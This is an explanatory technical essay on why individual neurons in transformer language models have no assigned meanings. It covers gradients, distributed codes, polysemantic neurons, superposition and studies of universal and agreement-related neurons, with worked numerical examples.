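# Why neurons in language models have no assigned meanings and share learned features

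## What a neuron is and what training asks of the network

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a fragment of a word) that might come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017, and much of a transformer consists of neurons, small computing units that all have the same form. A model's developers decide how many neurons it has, how they connect and which quantity training should reduce. They do not decide what any one neuron will respond to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

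Some neurons still acquire recognisable roles. In the mid-2010s, researchers inspected the neurons of older text-processing networks by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line, as Barez and colleagues recount. Many other neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, have to explain both kinds of neuron and determine how much they can learn by examining neurons one at a time.

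### One neuron, step by step

A transformer starts by turning each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. This vector, called the residual stream, runs through the whole model, and each layer reads from it and adds to it. Each transformer block has an attention layer, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, which works on each position separately and contains the neurons.

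Let x be the vector that an MLP layer reads at one position. Neuron i multiplies each entry of x by a weight, sums the products, adds a constant b_i and passes the total through a fixed function s, the nonlinearity. The result is the neuron's activation:

$$a_i = s(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

The vector w_i holds the neuron's read weights. The sum w_i · x is large when x points in roughly the direction of w_i, so the read weights determine which inputs make the neuron active. Each neuron also has a vector u_i of write weights, and the output of the layer is a sum over all its neurons:

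$$\text{output} = \sum_i a_i u_i$$

Many models also add a constant vector. The output then goes into the residual stream, where later layers can read it. Training sets all the weights, and they stay fixed while the model is in use, so a neuron can vary only how much of u_i it writes.

Suppose x has three dimensions, the read weights are (2, 1, 1), the constant is −1 and s is ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If x is (0.5, −1, 2), the weighted sum is 2, so the total and the activation are both 1. With write weights (0, 3, −1), the neuron adds (0, 3, −1) to the layer's output. If the last entry of x falls from 2 to 0.5, the total becomes −0.5, the activation is zero and the neuron adds nothing. Real models have thousands of dimensions in the residual stream and usually several times as many neurons in each layer. Many use smoother functions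 than ReLU. The models in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), for instance, use GELU, which multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

Some papers describe the same arithmetic as a memory. Following a proposal by Mor Geva and colleagues, *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) calls the read weights a "key" and the write weights the "value" retrieved when the input matches the key.

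The nonlinearity s is the reason to treat single neurons as units. Without it, one could mix the neurons' sums in any reversible way, undo the mixing in the write weights, and leave the output unchanged, so the neurons would be an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Because s acts on each neuron's sum separately, mixing the sums changes the output. This distinguishes the neurons' axes from all other directions, so researchers say that the layer has a privileged basis. As Barez and colleagues point out, the residual stream has no such step, so there is no comparable reason to expect its individual entries to have meaning. A privileged basis allows features to line up with neurons but does not force them to.

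Most recent models use a more elaborate neuron with two sets of read weights, g_i and v_i:

$$a_i = s(g_i \cdot x)\,(v_i \cdot x)$$

The first factor acts as a gate on the second. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) lists Llama 3 and Qwen3 among the models that use the SwiGLU version of this formula, and Gemma 2 as using the closely related GeGLU. The write weights work as before.

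The practical difference is that a ReLU neuron's activation is either zero or positive, whereas a gated neuron's can be strongly positive or strongly negative, as *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) explains. If g_i · x is 3, the Swish function, which SwiGLU uses for s, turns it into about 2.9. If v_i · x is 2, the activation is then about 5.7, and the neuron adds 5.7 times u_i to the residual stream; if v_i · x is −2, it subtracts the same amount. In one illustration from the paper, the gate detects whether a verb should come next, and v_i and u_i both lie along a direction for the word "review". Where a verb is due, the neuron strengthens whatever tendency towards or away from "review" is already in the residual stream. Understanding what a gated neuron responds to therefore requires looking at both its positive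 and negative activations. Which of the two counts as positive is a convention, since reversing the signs of v_i and u_i together leaves the output unchanged.

### What the loss contains

Training reduces a single number, the loss. In pretraining, the long first phase in which the model learns from a large body of text, the loss for one token is

$$L = -\ln p(\text{correct token})$$

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Say the text runs "The capital of France is Paris" and the model, having read the first five words, gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2. The loss is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. At a probability of 0.5 it would be 0.69, at 0.01 it would be 4.61, and at 1 it would be zero. Training averages this quantity over an enormous number of tokens and adjusts the weights to bring the average down.

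The loss formula contains a single probability and no a_i, w_i or u_i. Neurons affect the loss only by helping to produce that probability, and training changes each weight according to its effect on the final prediction. Two networks that give the same probabilities therefore have the same loss, whatever happens inside them. For example, swapping all the weights of neuron 7 with those of neuron 4,000 in the same layer only reorders the terms in the sum over i, so every prediction stays the same. Developers often add a penalty on large weights, but it follows the same rule throughout the layer and does not specify what any neuron should detect.

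Later training does not change this. After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model, partly with the same loss on examples of good answers and partly with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which gives the model's answers scores derived from people's preferences. Barez and colleagues class the second method as a behaviour-based safety measure. The score depends on the answer's text, not on which neurons helped produce it.

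To assign a meaning to a unit, developers would have to add something to the training. For example, they could reserve one unit for "this text is in French", label every training text as French or not, and add a second penalty for wrong values of that unit. If the unit gave 0.3 on a French text, a penalty of −ln 0.3 would add 1.20 to the loss, however well the model had predicted the next word. Concept bottleneck models, which pass their computation through a list of concepts that people chose beforehand, work in a similar way. Ordinary language models are trained without such labels.

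The task supplies values for a network's inputs and outputs. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, wrote that the hidden units between them are never "told" what their values should be, even during training. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, observed that a network with no hidden units has no internal representation and must use the coding that the outside world provides. A network with hidden units can develop its own code, and nothing in the loss requires that code to have one unit per human concept.

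### Features, directions and codes

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and can use, such as "this text is in French". Definitions differ. Barez and colleagues reserve the word for a structure in the activations that both predicts the presence of a concept and affects the model's behaviour. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) starts from the hypothesis that features are directions.

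The activations of a layer's neurons form a vector, and a feature's direction gives the proportions in which the feature changes them. In a layer of three neurons, a feature with the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) raises the first and third neurons in the proportion of three to four. Multiplying the activations by the direction, entry by entry, and summing the results gives an estimate of how strongly the feature is present. A feature with the direction (0, 1, 0) raises only the second neuron, which the first feature does not use. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal image classifier in which every feature has its own neuron, with one active only for the colour red and another only for a left-facing curve. Treating features as straight directions is an approximation, and Barez and colleagues collect cases in which networks represent something in a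 more complicated shape.

The choice between one neuron per feature and a pattern over many is the subject of Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*. In a local code each entity has its own unit. In a distributed code each entity is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in representing many entities. Here are four concepts in one local and two distributed codes, with 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one:

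| Concept | Local, four units | Distributed, two units | Distributed, three units |
|---|---|---|---|
| chimpanzee | 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 | 1 0 1 |
| gorilla | 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 | 1 0 0 |
| bus | 0 0 1 0 | 0 1 | 0 1 1 |
| tram | 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 | 0 1 0 |

Distributed codes need fewer units than local codes, because n on-off units have 2ⁿ different patterns but a local code uses them to cover only n concepts. However, distributed codes can be ambiguous when two concepts occur together. A gorilla and a bus unambiguously give 0 1 1 0 in the local code, but in the two-unit code they give 1 1, which is also the pattern for a chimpanzee. The three-unit code avoids that mistake, but a gorilla with a bus gives 1 1 1, and so does a chimpanzee with a tram. Olah (2023) works through similar codes for coloured shapes in an informal note, *Distributed Representations*, and makes the general point that only the local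 code can represent any set of items at once.

Reading a distributed code is also harder. No weighted sum of the three units, even with an added constant, gives 1 for the chimpanzee and 0 for the other three concepts. A neuron in the next layer can do this because it is nonlinear. With read weights (1, 0, 1), a constant of −1 and ReLU, its activation is 1 for the chimpanzee and 0 for everything else in the table.

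### Why overlap can be useful

Hinton and colleagues favoured distributed codes mainly because, they argued, such codes generalise automatically. Saving units mattered less to them. Someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will probably think it more likely that gorillas do too. A network will shift in the same way, without any extra mechanism, if its patterns for the two apes overlap.

For example, suppose we add an output for "likes onions" to the network with the three-unit code, with all its weights at zero. We then teach the network that chimpanzees like onions by raising the weights from the two units active for chimpanzees, the first and the third, to 0.5 each. The output for a chimpanzee is now 1. The output for a gorilla, which shares the first unit, is 0.5, although we taught the network nothing about gorillas. In the local code, only the weight from the chimpanzee unit would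 have changed, and the output for a gorilla would still be zero.

The output for a bus has also risen to 0.5, because buses share the third unit with chimpanzees. This is interference, an error in reading one feature caused by its overlap with another. Hinton and colleagues noted that generalisation and interference are the same effect, which is helpful between related items and harmful between unrelated ones. Fully separate patterns would eliminate both. Training on more examples can remove much of the harm. If further examples include gorillas that like onions and buses that do not, weights of (1, 0, 0) fit all the examples, and the output depends only on the unit that the two apes share.

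Recent evidence suggests that related features overlap usefully in language models. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) cite the 1986 argument against the idea that features overlap only because a model packs them in at random. They studied embeddings, the vectors with which a model first represents its tokens, and located 28 scales such as kind–cruel as directions in the embeddings of Gemma 3 models. The positions of 301 words along these directions correlated at 0.3 to 0.7 with ratings from a survey of 1,750 people. The directions overlapped a good deal, and three dimensions captured 40 to 55 per cent of the variation across all 28. Moving the vector for "winter" towards "beautiful" also made the model associate winter more with kindness, and across the scales such side effects were larger when the two directions overlapped more.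 When the researchers removed much of the overlap mathematically, agreement with the human ratings fell by about a fifth. These results concern embeddings, not MLP neurons, so they support the claim that related features overlap but don't show how often unrelated ones share a neuron.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated properties, and monosemantic if it responds to one. The third unit in the three-unit code, active for chimpanzees and buses, is polysemantic. Barez and colleagues also require that changing the neuron's activation affect the model's behaviour with respect to both properties. The definition says "seemingly" because people judge whether the properties are related. Smolensky held that units stand for fine-grained features below the level of the concepts people consciously use. On that view, a neuron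 that responds to seemingly unrelated properties may have a single role for which there is no word.

In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping feature directions. If the four concepts in the table are the features, the three-unit code holds them in superposition, but the number of features depends on what one counts as a feature. Olah distinguishes superposition from composition, in which a network represents an object by combining features that each have their own unit, as "red" and "square" together represent a red square. In the example, the first unit stands for "ape" and the second for "vehicle", which is composition, while unrelated concepts share the third.

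Superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons, is one candidate explanation of polysemantic neurons, because some neurons then have to respond to several features. But polysemantic neurons don't imply superposition, since they can also occur when a layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own. For example, two features in a layer of two neurons could have the directions (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7). These directions are orthogonal, yet both neurons respond to both features. Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that polysemantic neurons can arise in networks with at least as many neurons as features, and Barez and colleagues cite this work as a reason for caution.

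## How a shared error signal gives neurons their roles

The loss determines how every neuron changes, even though its formula has no terms for individual neurons. After each batch of text, the training program computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The formula for one neuron's gradient fits on one line, and most of what training can and cannot do to a neuron follows from it.

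### The gradient for one neuron

The error signal starts at the model's output, where a transformer gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. With the loss −ln p(correct token), the gradient for a token's score is its probability, minus 1 if the token is correct. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2 and "Paris" comes next, the gradient for its score is −0.8, so raising the score would lower the loss. For a wrong token with a probability of 0.3, the gradient is +0.3.

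Backpropagation, which Rumelhart and colleagues set out in 1986, uses the chain rule to carry these numbers backwards through the model. At every MLP layer, it produces a vector D for each position in the text, with one entry for each entry of the layer's output. If an entry of D is −0.5, adding a small amount to the corresponding entry of the output would lower the loss by half that amount. D includes every way the layer's output at that position affects the loss, including through predictions at later positions. All the neurons in the layer share the same D.

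The layer's output is the sum of a_i u_i over its neurons, so a small rise in a_i changes the loss at the rate u_i · D. The chain rule then gives the gradients for the neuron's read and write weights:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = (u_i \cdot D)\; s'(w_i \cdot x + b_i)\; x \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial u_i} = a_i D$$

Here s′ is the slope of the nonlinearity. The simplest form of training updates each weight by subtracting its gradient times a small constant, the step size.

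The factor u_i · D measures how writing more of u_i would have changed the loss on this token. It is negative if the loss would have fallen and zero if it would have stayed the same. The slope s′ is 1 for an active ReLU neuron and 0 for an inactive one, so a token on which the neuron is inactive leaves its read weights unchanged. The write weights also stay unchanged, because a_i is zero. The cut-off is less sharp with GELU, whose slope is not exactly zero for negative totals. The factor x means that each token moves the read weights directly towards or away from the input that the layer received there.

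Gated neurons follow the same pattern. The gradient for g_i is (u_i · D) s′(g_i · x)(v_i · x) x, and the gradient for v_i is (u_i · D) s(g_i · x) x, so each half of the neuron scales the changes to the other half. In both kinds of neuron, the rest of the layer affects the gradient only through D, and no term compares what neuron i responds to with what its neighbours respond to.

### One update, and the start of a division of labour

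Suppose a layer has two ReLU neurons, no constants and a single output number. The input is (1, 1) and the target output is 1. The loss is half the squared error, so D is the output minus the target, and the step size is 0.1. The activations are 0.7 and 0.6. The output is 0.65, so D is −0.35.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Read weights before | (0.6, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.5) |
| Write weight before | 0.5 | 0.5 |
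| Gradient for read weights | (−0.175, −0.175) | (−0.175, −0.175) |
| Gradient for write weight | −0.245 | −0.21 |
| Read weights after | (0.6175, 0.1175) | (0.1175, 0.5175) |
| Write weight after | 0.5245 | 0.521 |

The output rises to 0.716 and the loss falls from 0.061 to 0.040. Both neurons move the same way because both were active and both write in the direction that reduces the error. Each responds to the whole error of 0.35, which is not divided between them.

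The neurons' roles begin to separate when an input activates only one of them. Suppose the next input is (1, −1), again with a target of 1. Neuron 1 has a total of 0.5, but neuron 2 has a total of −0.4 and is inactive. The output is 0.262, so D is −0.738. Neuron 1's read weights change to about (0.656, 0.079), while neuron 2's stay the same. Neuron 1 now responds more strongly to inputs like (1, −1). An input of (−1, 1) would have changed neuron 2's weights instead.

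In a language model, the same process can give a neuron a recognisable role without anyone labelling the text. For example, a neuron's starting weights might happen to make it slightly more active on French text than on other text. Early in training, the model gives French continuations too little probability, so on those tokens −D points, on average, towards outputs that would raise that probability. The neuron's write weights accumulate that direction. Once they have, u_i · D is usually negative on French text, so the read weights move towards what French inputs have in common. This makes the neuron more active on French text, which makes its next updates there larger.

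This account is simplified, because a neuron's starting weights also make it slightly active on many other kinds of text. If one of these is recipes, and the neuron's output there also helps lower the loss, the neuron can end up responding to both kinds of text. This can happen even when the layer has more neurons than it needs, as in the small networks studied by Lecomte and colleagues.

### Why the starting weights must differ

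The neurons in the example could separate only because they began with different weights. If both had started with read weights of (0.35, 0.3) and a write weight of 0.5, the output would again be 0.65, but the two neurons would have identical gradients. After one update, both would have read weights of (0.3675, 0.3175) and a write weight of about 0.523. Every later update would also change them identically, so training on more text would never separate them. Together they would produce the same output as one neuron with twice the write weight.

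Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, pointed out this problem and avoided it by starting from small random weights between −0.3 and 0.3. The problem arises only if the neurons' read weights and write weights both match. If the read weights matched but the write weights were 0.5 and 0.2, u_i · D would differ between the neurons, and their read weights would differ after the first update.

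Random starting weights also make it arbitrary which neuron takes which role. If a developer swapped the starting weights of neurons 7 and 4,000 and repeated the training on the same text in the same order, the two neurons would swap roles.

How much a neuron learns depends on what the other neurons already contribute. If the first example had a third neuron that contributed 0.35 to the output, the output would be exactly 1 and D would be zero. No neuron would change, even though the first two are active and write in a useful direction. In a language model, the gradient on a token never quite reaches zero, because the probability of the correct token never quite reaches 1, but it does become small. The gradient for the correct token's score is −0.8 when the token's probability is 0.2, and −0.01 when it is 0.99. A neuron that could detect French gets little signal to do so if other neurons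 already supply that information, even if the model's predictions depend heavily on it.

Training also adds up the gradients from many tokens, so a neuron's write weights stop changing when a_i D averages to zero. This happens when the remaining errors have no consistent direction on the tokens where the neuron is active, though individual errors may still be large.

This does not prevent duplication. Two neurons that are active at the same time both respond to the full error, as in the first update, and both may continue to correct part of it. Hinton observed that a penalty on large weights can encourage this. After every update he shrank all the weights by 0.2 per cent, which is equivalent to penalising the sum of their squares. Sometimes two units then developed very similar weights, each half as large as a single unit would have needed. Splitting a weight this way lowers the penalty,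 because the squares of two weights of 0.5 add up to 0.5, whereas the square of one weight of 1 is 1.

### Why neurons are special axes without being pure ones

A layer of neurons has a privileged basis, which means that rotating the neurons' totals before the nonlinearity and undoing the rotation afterwards changes the result. For example, suppose two ReLU neurons have totals (1, −1). ReLU turns these into (1, 0). If the totals are first rotated by 45 degrees, they become (1.41, 0), ReLU leaves them unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The results differ because ReLU acts on each entry separately and the rotation changes the entries. Reordering the neurons is still harmless, and so is doubling a ReLU neuron's read weights and constant while halving its write weights, but neither of these mixes two neurons.

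Elhage and colleagues suggest that a privileged basis may encourage features to line up with neurons. Whether it does depends partly on what the layer has to compute. If the layer must register a feature only above some threshold, regardless of anything else in the text, a neuron that reads that feature alone does the job directly. Other tasks call for mixtures. Suppose that a layer has to multiply two quantities, p and q, and that its nonlinearity squares each neuron's total. A neuron that reads only p gives p², a neuron that reads only q gives q², and no weighted sum of these is the product. But two neurons that read p + q and p − q solve the problem exactly:

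$$pq = \tfrac{1}{4}(p+q)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(p-q)^2$$

If someone tested these neurons with p and then with q, each would respond to both quantities. This happens even though the layer has as many neurons as quantities and does exactly what the loss rewards.

Neurons can also respond to two features when there is no such computational benefit. Orthogonal feature directions are enough. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts with two features that each have their own neuron and rotates their directions by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). If the first feature has a strength of 2 and the second a strength of 1, the neurons' activations are (2.12, 0.71). Multiplying these by the matching entries of the first direction and summing gives 2, and doing the same with the second direction gives 1, so both strengths are recovered exactly, without interference.

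For this reason, Shi and colleagues define superposition by the directions of features rather than the responses of neurons. Under their definition, taken from earlier work, features are in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder can still recover each feature to a chosen accuracy. A rotation changes which neurons respond to a feature but not how much the directions overlap.

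A layer of neurons can use such a rotation only within limits. If the first feature had a strength of 1 and the second a strength of 2, the second activation would have to be −0.71, which a gated neuron can produce but a ReLU neuron cannot. A ReLU layer can avoid this by adding constants that keep both totals positive, which a later layer subtracts, but its neurons then pass on their totals unchanged and the nonlinearity has no effect. The rotation loses no information when a layer only transmits the two features, but the choice of axes affects the result when the layer applies a threshold to them.

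### Roles that emerged in early networks

The gradient formula describes only one training step, so researchers have to train networks and inspect them to find out what thousands of steps produce. Hinton did this in 1986 with a task small enough that he could examine the weights on a single page.

He drew up two family trees, one English and one Italian, with the same structure and 12 people each. Together they contain 104 facts of the form "Colin has aunt Jennifer", using 12 relationships such as father, niece and uncle. The network received a person and a relationship and had to output the other person or people. Each of the 24 people and 12 relationships had its own input unit, so the inputs did not encode which people were similar. The person units fed a group of only 6 hidden units, the relationship units fed another 6, and two further hidden layers led to the 24 outputs.

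Hinton trained the network on 100 of the facts, going through them 1,500 times, and it learned them all. He worked out the roles of several hidden units from their weights. One of the six person units mainly separated English people from Italians. Another encoded the person's generation, with intermediate activity for the middle one, and a third encoded the branch of the family. The training data contained none of these properties. They are useful because the two family trees have the same structure, so a unit for "oldest generation" helps to answer questions about both families.

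None of the six person units encoded the person's sex, which surprised Hinton at first. His explanation, which fits the formula well, was that every relationship in the task already determines the sex of the answer, so the first person's sex adds nothing. An aunt, for example, is a woman no matter whose aunt she is. One of the six relationship units did encode the sex of the answer. Hinton expected that a relationship such as "spouse", for which the first person's sex matters, would have created more pressure to represent it.

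The network also generalised. Hinton trained it twice from different random weights and tested it on the four facts he had held back. It got all four right in one run and three in the other. This is a very small test, and Hinton did not claim that each unit had one clear meaning. But the experiment shows that backpropagation can give single units roles that people recognise, even when the training data don't include those roles.

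*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford et al., 2017) describes a much more striking case in a language model. The model was a recurrent network, which reads text in order and updates a vector of units as it goes. It was trained to predict the next byte, roughly the next character, of Amazon product reviews. One unit tracked whether a review was positive or negative and directly influenced the text the model generated. Such a model could plausibly learn to represent sentiment because sentiment affects which words come next throughout a review, but the error signal does not favor storing that information in a single unit.

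Most of it may not. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, trained simple classifiers to judge the sentiment of reviews from the final state of Radford and colleagues' network. They used all the units, then the sentiment unit alone, then every unit except that one. The accuracies, in per cent, were as follows:

| Units available to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
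|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.8 | 87.5 | 91.4 | 92.3 |
| Sentiment unit only | 88.5 | 84.5 | 88.3 | 91.5 |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.9 | 87.0 | 90.7 | 91.8 |

Leaving out the sentiment unit lowered performance by less than one percentage point on three datasets and didn't lower it on the fourth. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on random sets of 100 units, and most of these did better than the sentiment unit alone. They concluded that a meaningful amount of information about sentiment lies elsewhere in the network.

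That conclusion seems right, but the unit was still highly informative. One unit came within about three points of the full network on every dataset, and it took roughly 100 units to match it. Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit only from the classifier's input and then trained a new classifier. They did not switch it off inside the language model, so their result doesn't show how much the model relied on it when generating text.

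When they retrained the language model from scratch, a strongly predictive unit appeared again but with the opposite sign, so activity that had meant "positive" now meant "negative". We would expect this if training rewards encoding the information and the starting weights determine the details of how it is encoded. Later language models seem to represent sentiment less locally. According to *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, a single direction in the activations captures most of it across a range of models, and a small subset of neurons and attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention layer) is involved in computing it.

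### Which roles recur and which ones last

The sentiment unit raises the question of how many neurons reappear when the same model is trained several times from different random weights, which cannot be answered from the formula. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues studied this using five GPT-2 models trained from different random starting weights. Because the numbering of neurons is arbitrary, they compared every neuron in one model with every neuron in another, computing the correlation between each pair's activations on 100 million tokens of text.

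Between 1 and 5 per cent of the neurons were "universal", meaning they consistently had a counterpart in the other models that was active on the same inputs. These neurons usually had clear interpretations. Some also had the same function in each model, such as making the next token more or less likely to belong to a particular set.

The text and the architecture seem to be enough to produce the roles of a small fraction of neurons, whatever the starting weights. The other 95 per cent or more may still represent features that the models share, because two models can represent the same features along directions that combine their neurons differently. A comparison of single neurons would miss the match. The low rate of matching neurons does suggest that training leaves open how most of what a model represents is distributed across its neurons.

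*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training. Universal neurons appeared early and became steadily more common, especially in the deeper layers. Over 80 per cent of those found at one stage were still universal at the next stage examined.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, October 2026) is the most detailed record of how neurons take over a particular job. It examines subject–verb agreement in Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published copies saved during training. The experiments used the billion-parameter pythia-1b and ten training runs of the smaller pythia-410m. The models had to continue phrases such as "The key to the cabinet" with "is" and "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". A model got credit only if it preferred the correct verb in both versions.

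All the models learned this quickly. At step 512 of 143,000 in training, none reached 2 per cent accuracy. By step 2,000, pythia-1b reached 99 per cent, and the median of the smaller models was 97 per cent. These figures fell slightly by the final step, to 95 and 92 per cent respectively.

Yao and colleagues then looked for the neurons responsible at the subject of the phrase ("key" or "keys"). They first ranked all the neurons by multiplying each activation by a gradient. This gradient plays the part of u_i · D, except that it measures the effect on the model's preference for the right verb instead of the effect on the loss. A ranking of this kind is only an estimate, so they tested it by changing the activations. Replacing the chosen neurons' activations with averages had to remove at least half of the preference. Replacing them with their values from the other version of the phrase had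 to shift the preference at least half as far as changing the noun itself. The researchers estimated the smallest number of top-ranked neurons that passed both tests at each of several training steps:

| Training run | 2,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 18,000 | 50,000 | 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pythia-1b | 555 | 83 | 42 | 21 | 41 | 31 |
| pythia-410m, seed 1 | 462 | 170 | 85 | 22 | 12 | 6 |
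| pythia-410m, seed 9 | 472 | 154 | 47 | 24 | 36 | 58 |
| pythia-410m, seed 4 | 446 | 357 | 349 | 160 | 35 | 255 |

In pythia-1b, which has about 131,000 neurons, the count fell from 555 neurons to 31 while accuracy barely changed. Among the eight smaller runs that trained normally, the median final count was 14, with seed 1 ending with the fewest neurons and seed 9 with the most. The decline is not perfectly smooth, and it depends somewhat on the threshold. When Yao and colleagues required 70 per cent of the effect instead of 50, the count for pythia-1b rose again at the last step. They think this is because neurons at the position of the prediction, which the count leaves out, had begun to contribute part of the effect. Other researchers have found similarly small sets of neurons for agreement in finished models.

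Most of the neurons that remained had been involved earlier. All 21 neurons in the set for pythia-1b at step 18,000 were already among the 42 at step 8,000, and 18 of them were still in the set at the end. The smaller models showed the same pattern in most runs. Many neurons kept contributing to agreement while the path from them to the prediction changed. Early in training, two attention heads in the last layer of pythia-1b carried information about number from the subject to the position just before the verb. By step 18,000, a head two layers below had become the most important, and many of the neurons that had supplied information to the original heads came to supply it to this one.

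Seed 4 is one of two runs in which the loss suddenly jumped during training. In both, the number of neurons used for agreement rose sharply at the jump. At the final step, seed 4 used only 1 of the 35 neurons it had used for agreement at step 50,000, and the other run used none of its 12. Other neurons could evidently do the same work, so the persistence seen in the normal runs need not mean that particular neurons were uniquely suited to agreement. They may have kept that role because, as long as they filled it, little error was left to shift it to other neurons.

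The gradient formula is consistent with all of this but does not predict the decline from hundreds of neurons to a few dozen. It has no term that favours using fewer neurons, and once a model gets agreement right, D is small on these phrases. Yao and colleagues say they have no explanation for the decline, but they hypothesise that the early, diffuse set of neurons, assembled from whatever features happened to be useful, acts as a scaffold for a smaller and more specialised set. The formula gives the next change to every weight from the current weights and the next batch of text, but finding out which neurons will take on a role, how many will share it and how long they will keep it still requires training the network and examining it.

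## How many features fit in a layer, in theory

By the end of training, pythia-1b relied on a few dozen neurons for subject–verb agreement, which is only one of many regularities in text. Whether neurons have to be involved in several regularities each depends on how many features a layer can hold. This is partly a mathematical question, because we can choose feature directions and weights by hand and calculate what a later layer could recover from them.

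In a transformer, "more features than dimensions" can refer to the dimensions of the residual stream or to the neurons of an MLP layer. Suppose a model's residual stream has 1,000 dimensions, each MLP layer has 4,000 neurons, and the model has to keep track of 3,000 features. The residual stream cannot hold 3,000 orthogonal directions, so some features must overlap there. The MLP layer could still give every feature its own neuron, and features would have to share neurons only if there were more than 4,000 of them. Superposition in the residual stream is therefore not evidence that neurons have to be polysemantic. Most of the theory is about storing features, and it applies to any vector of activations. A smaller and more recent part is about what neurons can compute.

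### Reading one feature out of a sum

Let N features share a vector h with m entries. Feature j has a strength f_j, which is zero when the feature is absent, and a direction d_j of length one. The vector is the sum of the directions, each multiplied by its strength:

$$h = \sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j\, d_j$$

Reading feature i along its own direction gives

$$d_i \cdot h = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j\,(d_i \cdot d_j)$$

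The sum on the right is the interference. Each term is the strength of another feature times its overlap with feature i, so absent features contribute nothing. If "French" has an overlap of 0.1 with "recipe" and −0.2 with "contract", and every feature present has a strength of 1, then the reading for "French" is 1.1 on a French recipe, 0.8 on a French contract and 0.1 on an English recipe.

A readout can use a different direction from the feature's own. The directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) overlap by 0.6, but the readouts (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) recover both strengths exactly, because each is orthogonal to the other feature's direction. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that a linear readout can work even when nearly all the feature directions in a layer point almost the same way. The overlap that has to be small is between each feature's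 readout and the other features' directions. But once there are more features than dimensions, no set of linear readouts can remove all the interference.

### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest possible case. Features A and B are each either 0 or 1, and they share a single number, h = A − B. One readout applies ReLU to h to get A and to −h to get B. If each feature is present with probability 0.05, independently of the other, the best linear readout of A is 0.05 + 0.5h.

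| Features present | Probability | h | ReLU readout of A and B | Linear readout of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.9025 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0.05 |
| A only | 0.0475 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0.55 |
| B only | 0.0475 | −1 | 0, 1 | −0.45 |
| both | 0.0025 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0.05 |

The ReLU readout fails only when both features are present, and then it misses both. Its expected squared error, summed over the two features, is 2 × 0.0025, or 0.005. Storing A perfectly and always reporting B as absent has an error of 0.05, ten times as large. The advantage of sharing the dimension depends on how sparse the features are. If each feature is present with probability p, sharing has an error of 2p² and dropping one feature has an error of p, so sharing is better only when p is below one half.

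The ReLU readout explains about 95 per cent of the variance of each feature. The best linear readout explains exactly 50 per cent, however rare the features are, because half of the variation in h always comes from the other feature. Shi and colleagues therefore warn that a low score for a linear probe (a linear classifier or predictor trained on activations) does not show that a feature is absent.

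This code saves dimensions but not neurons. In a transformer, h could be one dimension of the residual stream, and the next MLP layer would need one ReLU neuron to read A and another to read B.

### Three features in a plane

With three features and two dimensions, the most even arrangement places the directions 120 degrees apart. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with colours. Red is (1, 0), green is (−0.5, 0.87) and blue is (−0.5, −0.87), so every pair has an overlap of −0.5. If only red is present, with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 0. This works for any of the three colours at any strength.

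Two colours present at once cause errors. If red and green each have a strength of 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. ReLU sets the negative reading to zero, which leaves the right two colours at half their strength. If red has a strength of 1 and green only 0.4, the readings are 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7, so ReLU sets the green reading to zero too.

A decoder that compares the readings can recover the correct strengths if at least one colour is absent. An absent colour has the lowest reading, and subtracting that reading from all three and multiplying by two thirds gives 1, 0.4 and 0. So the plane contained the information about green, but a weighted sum followed by ReLU did not extract it.

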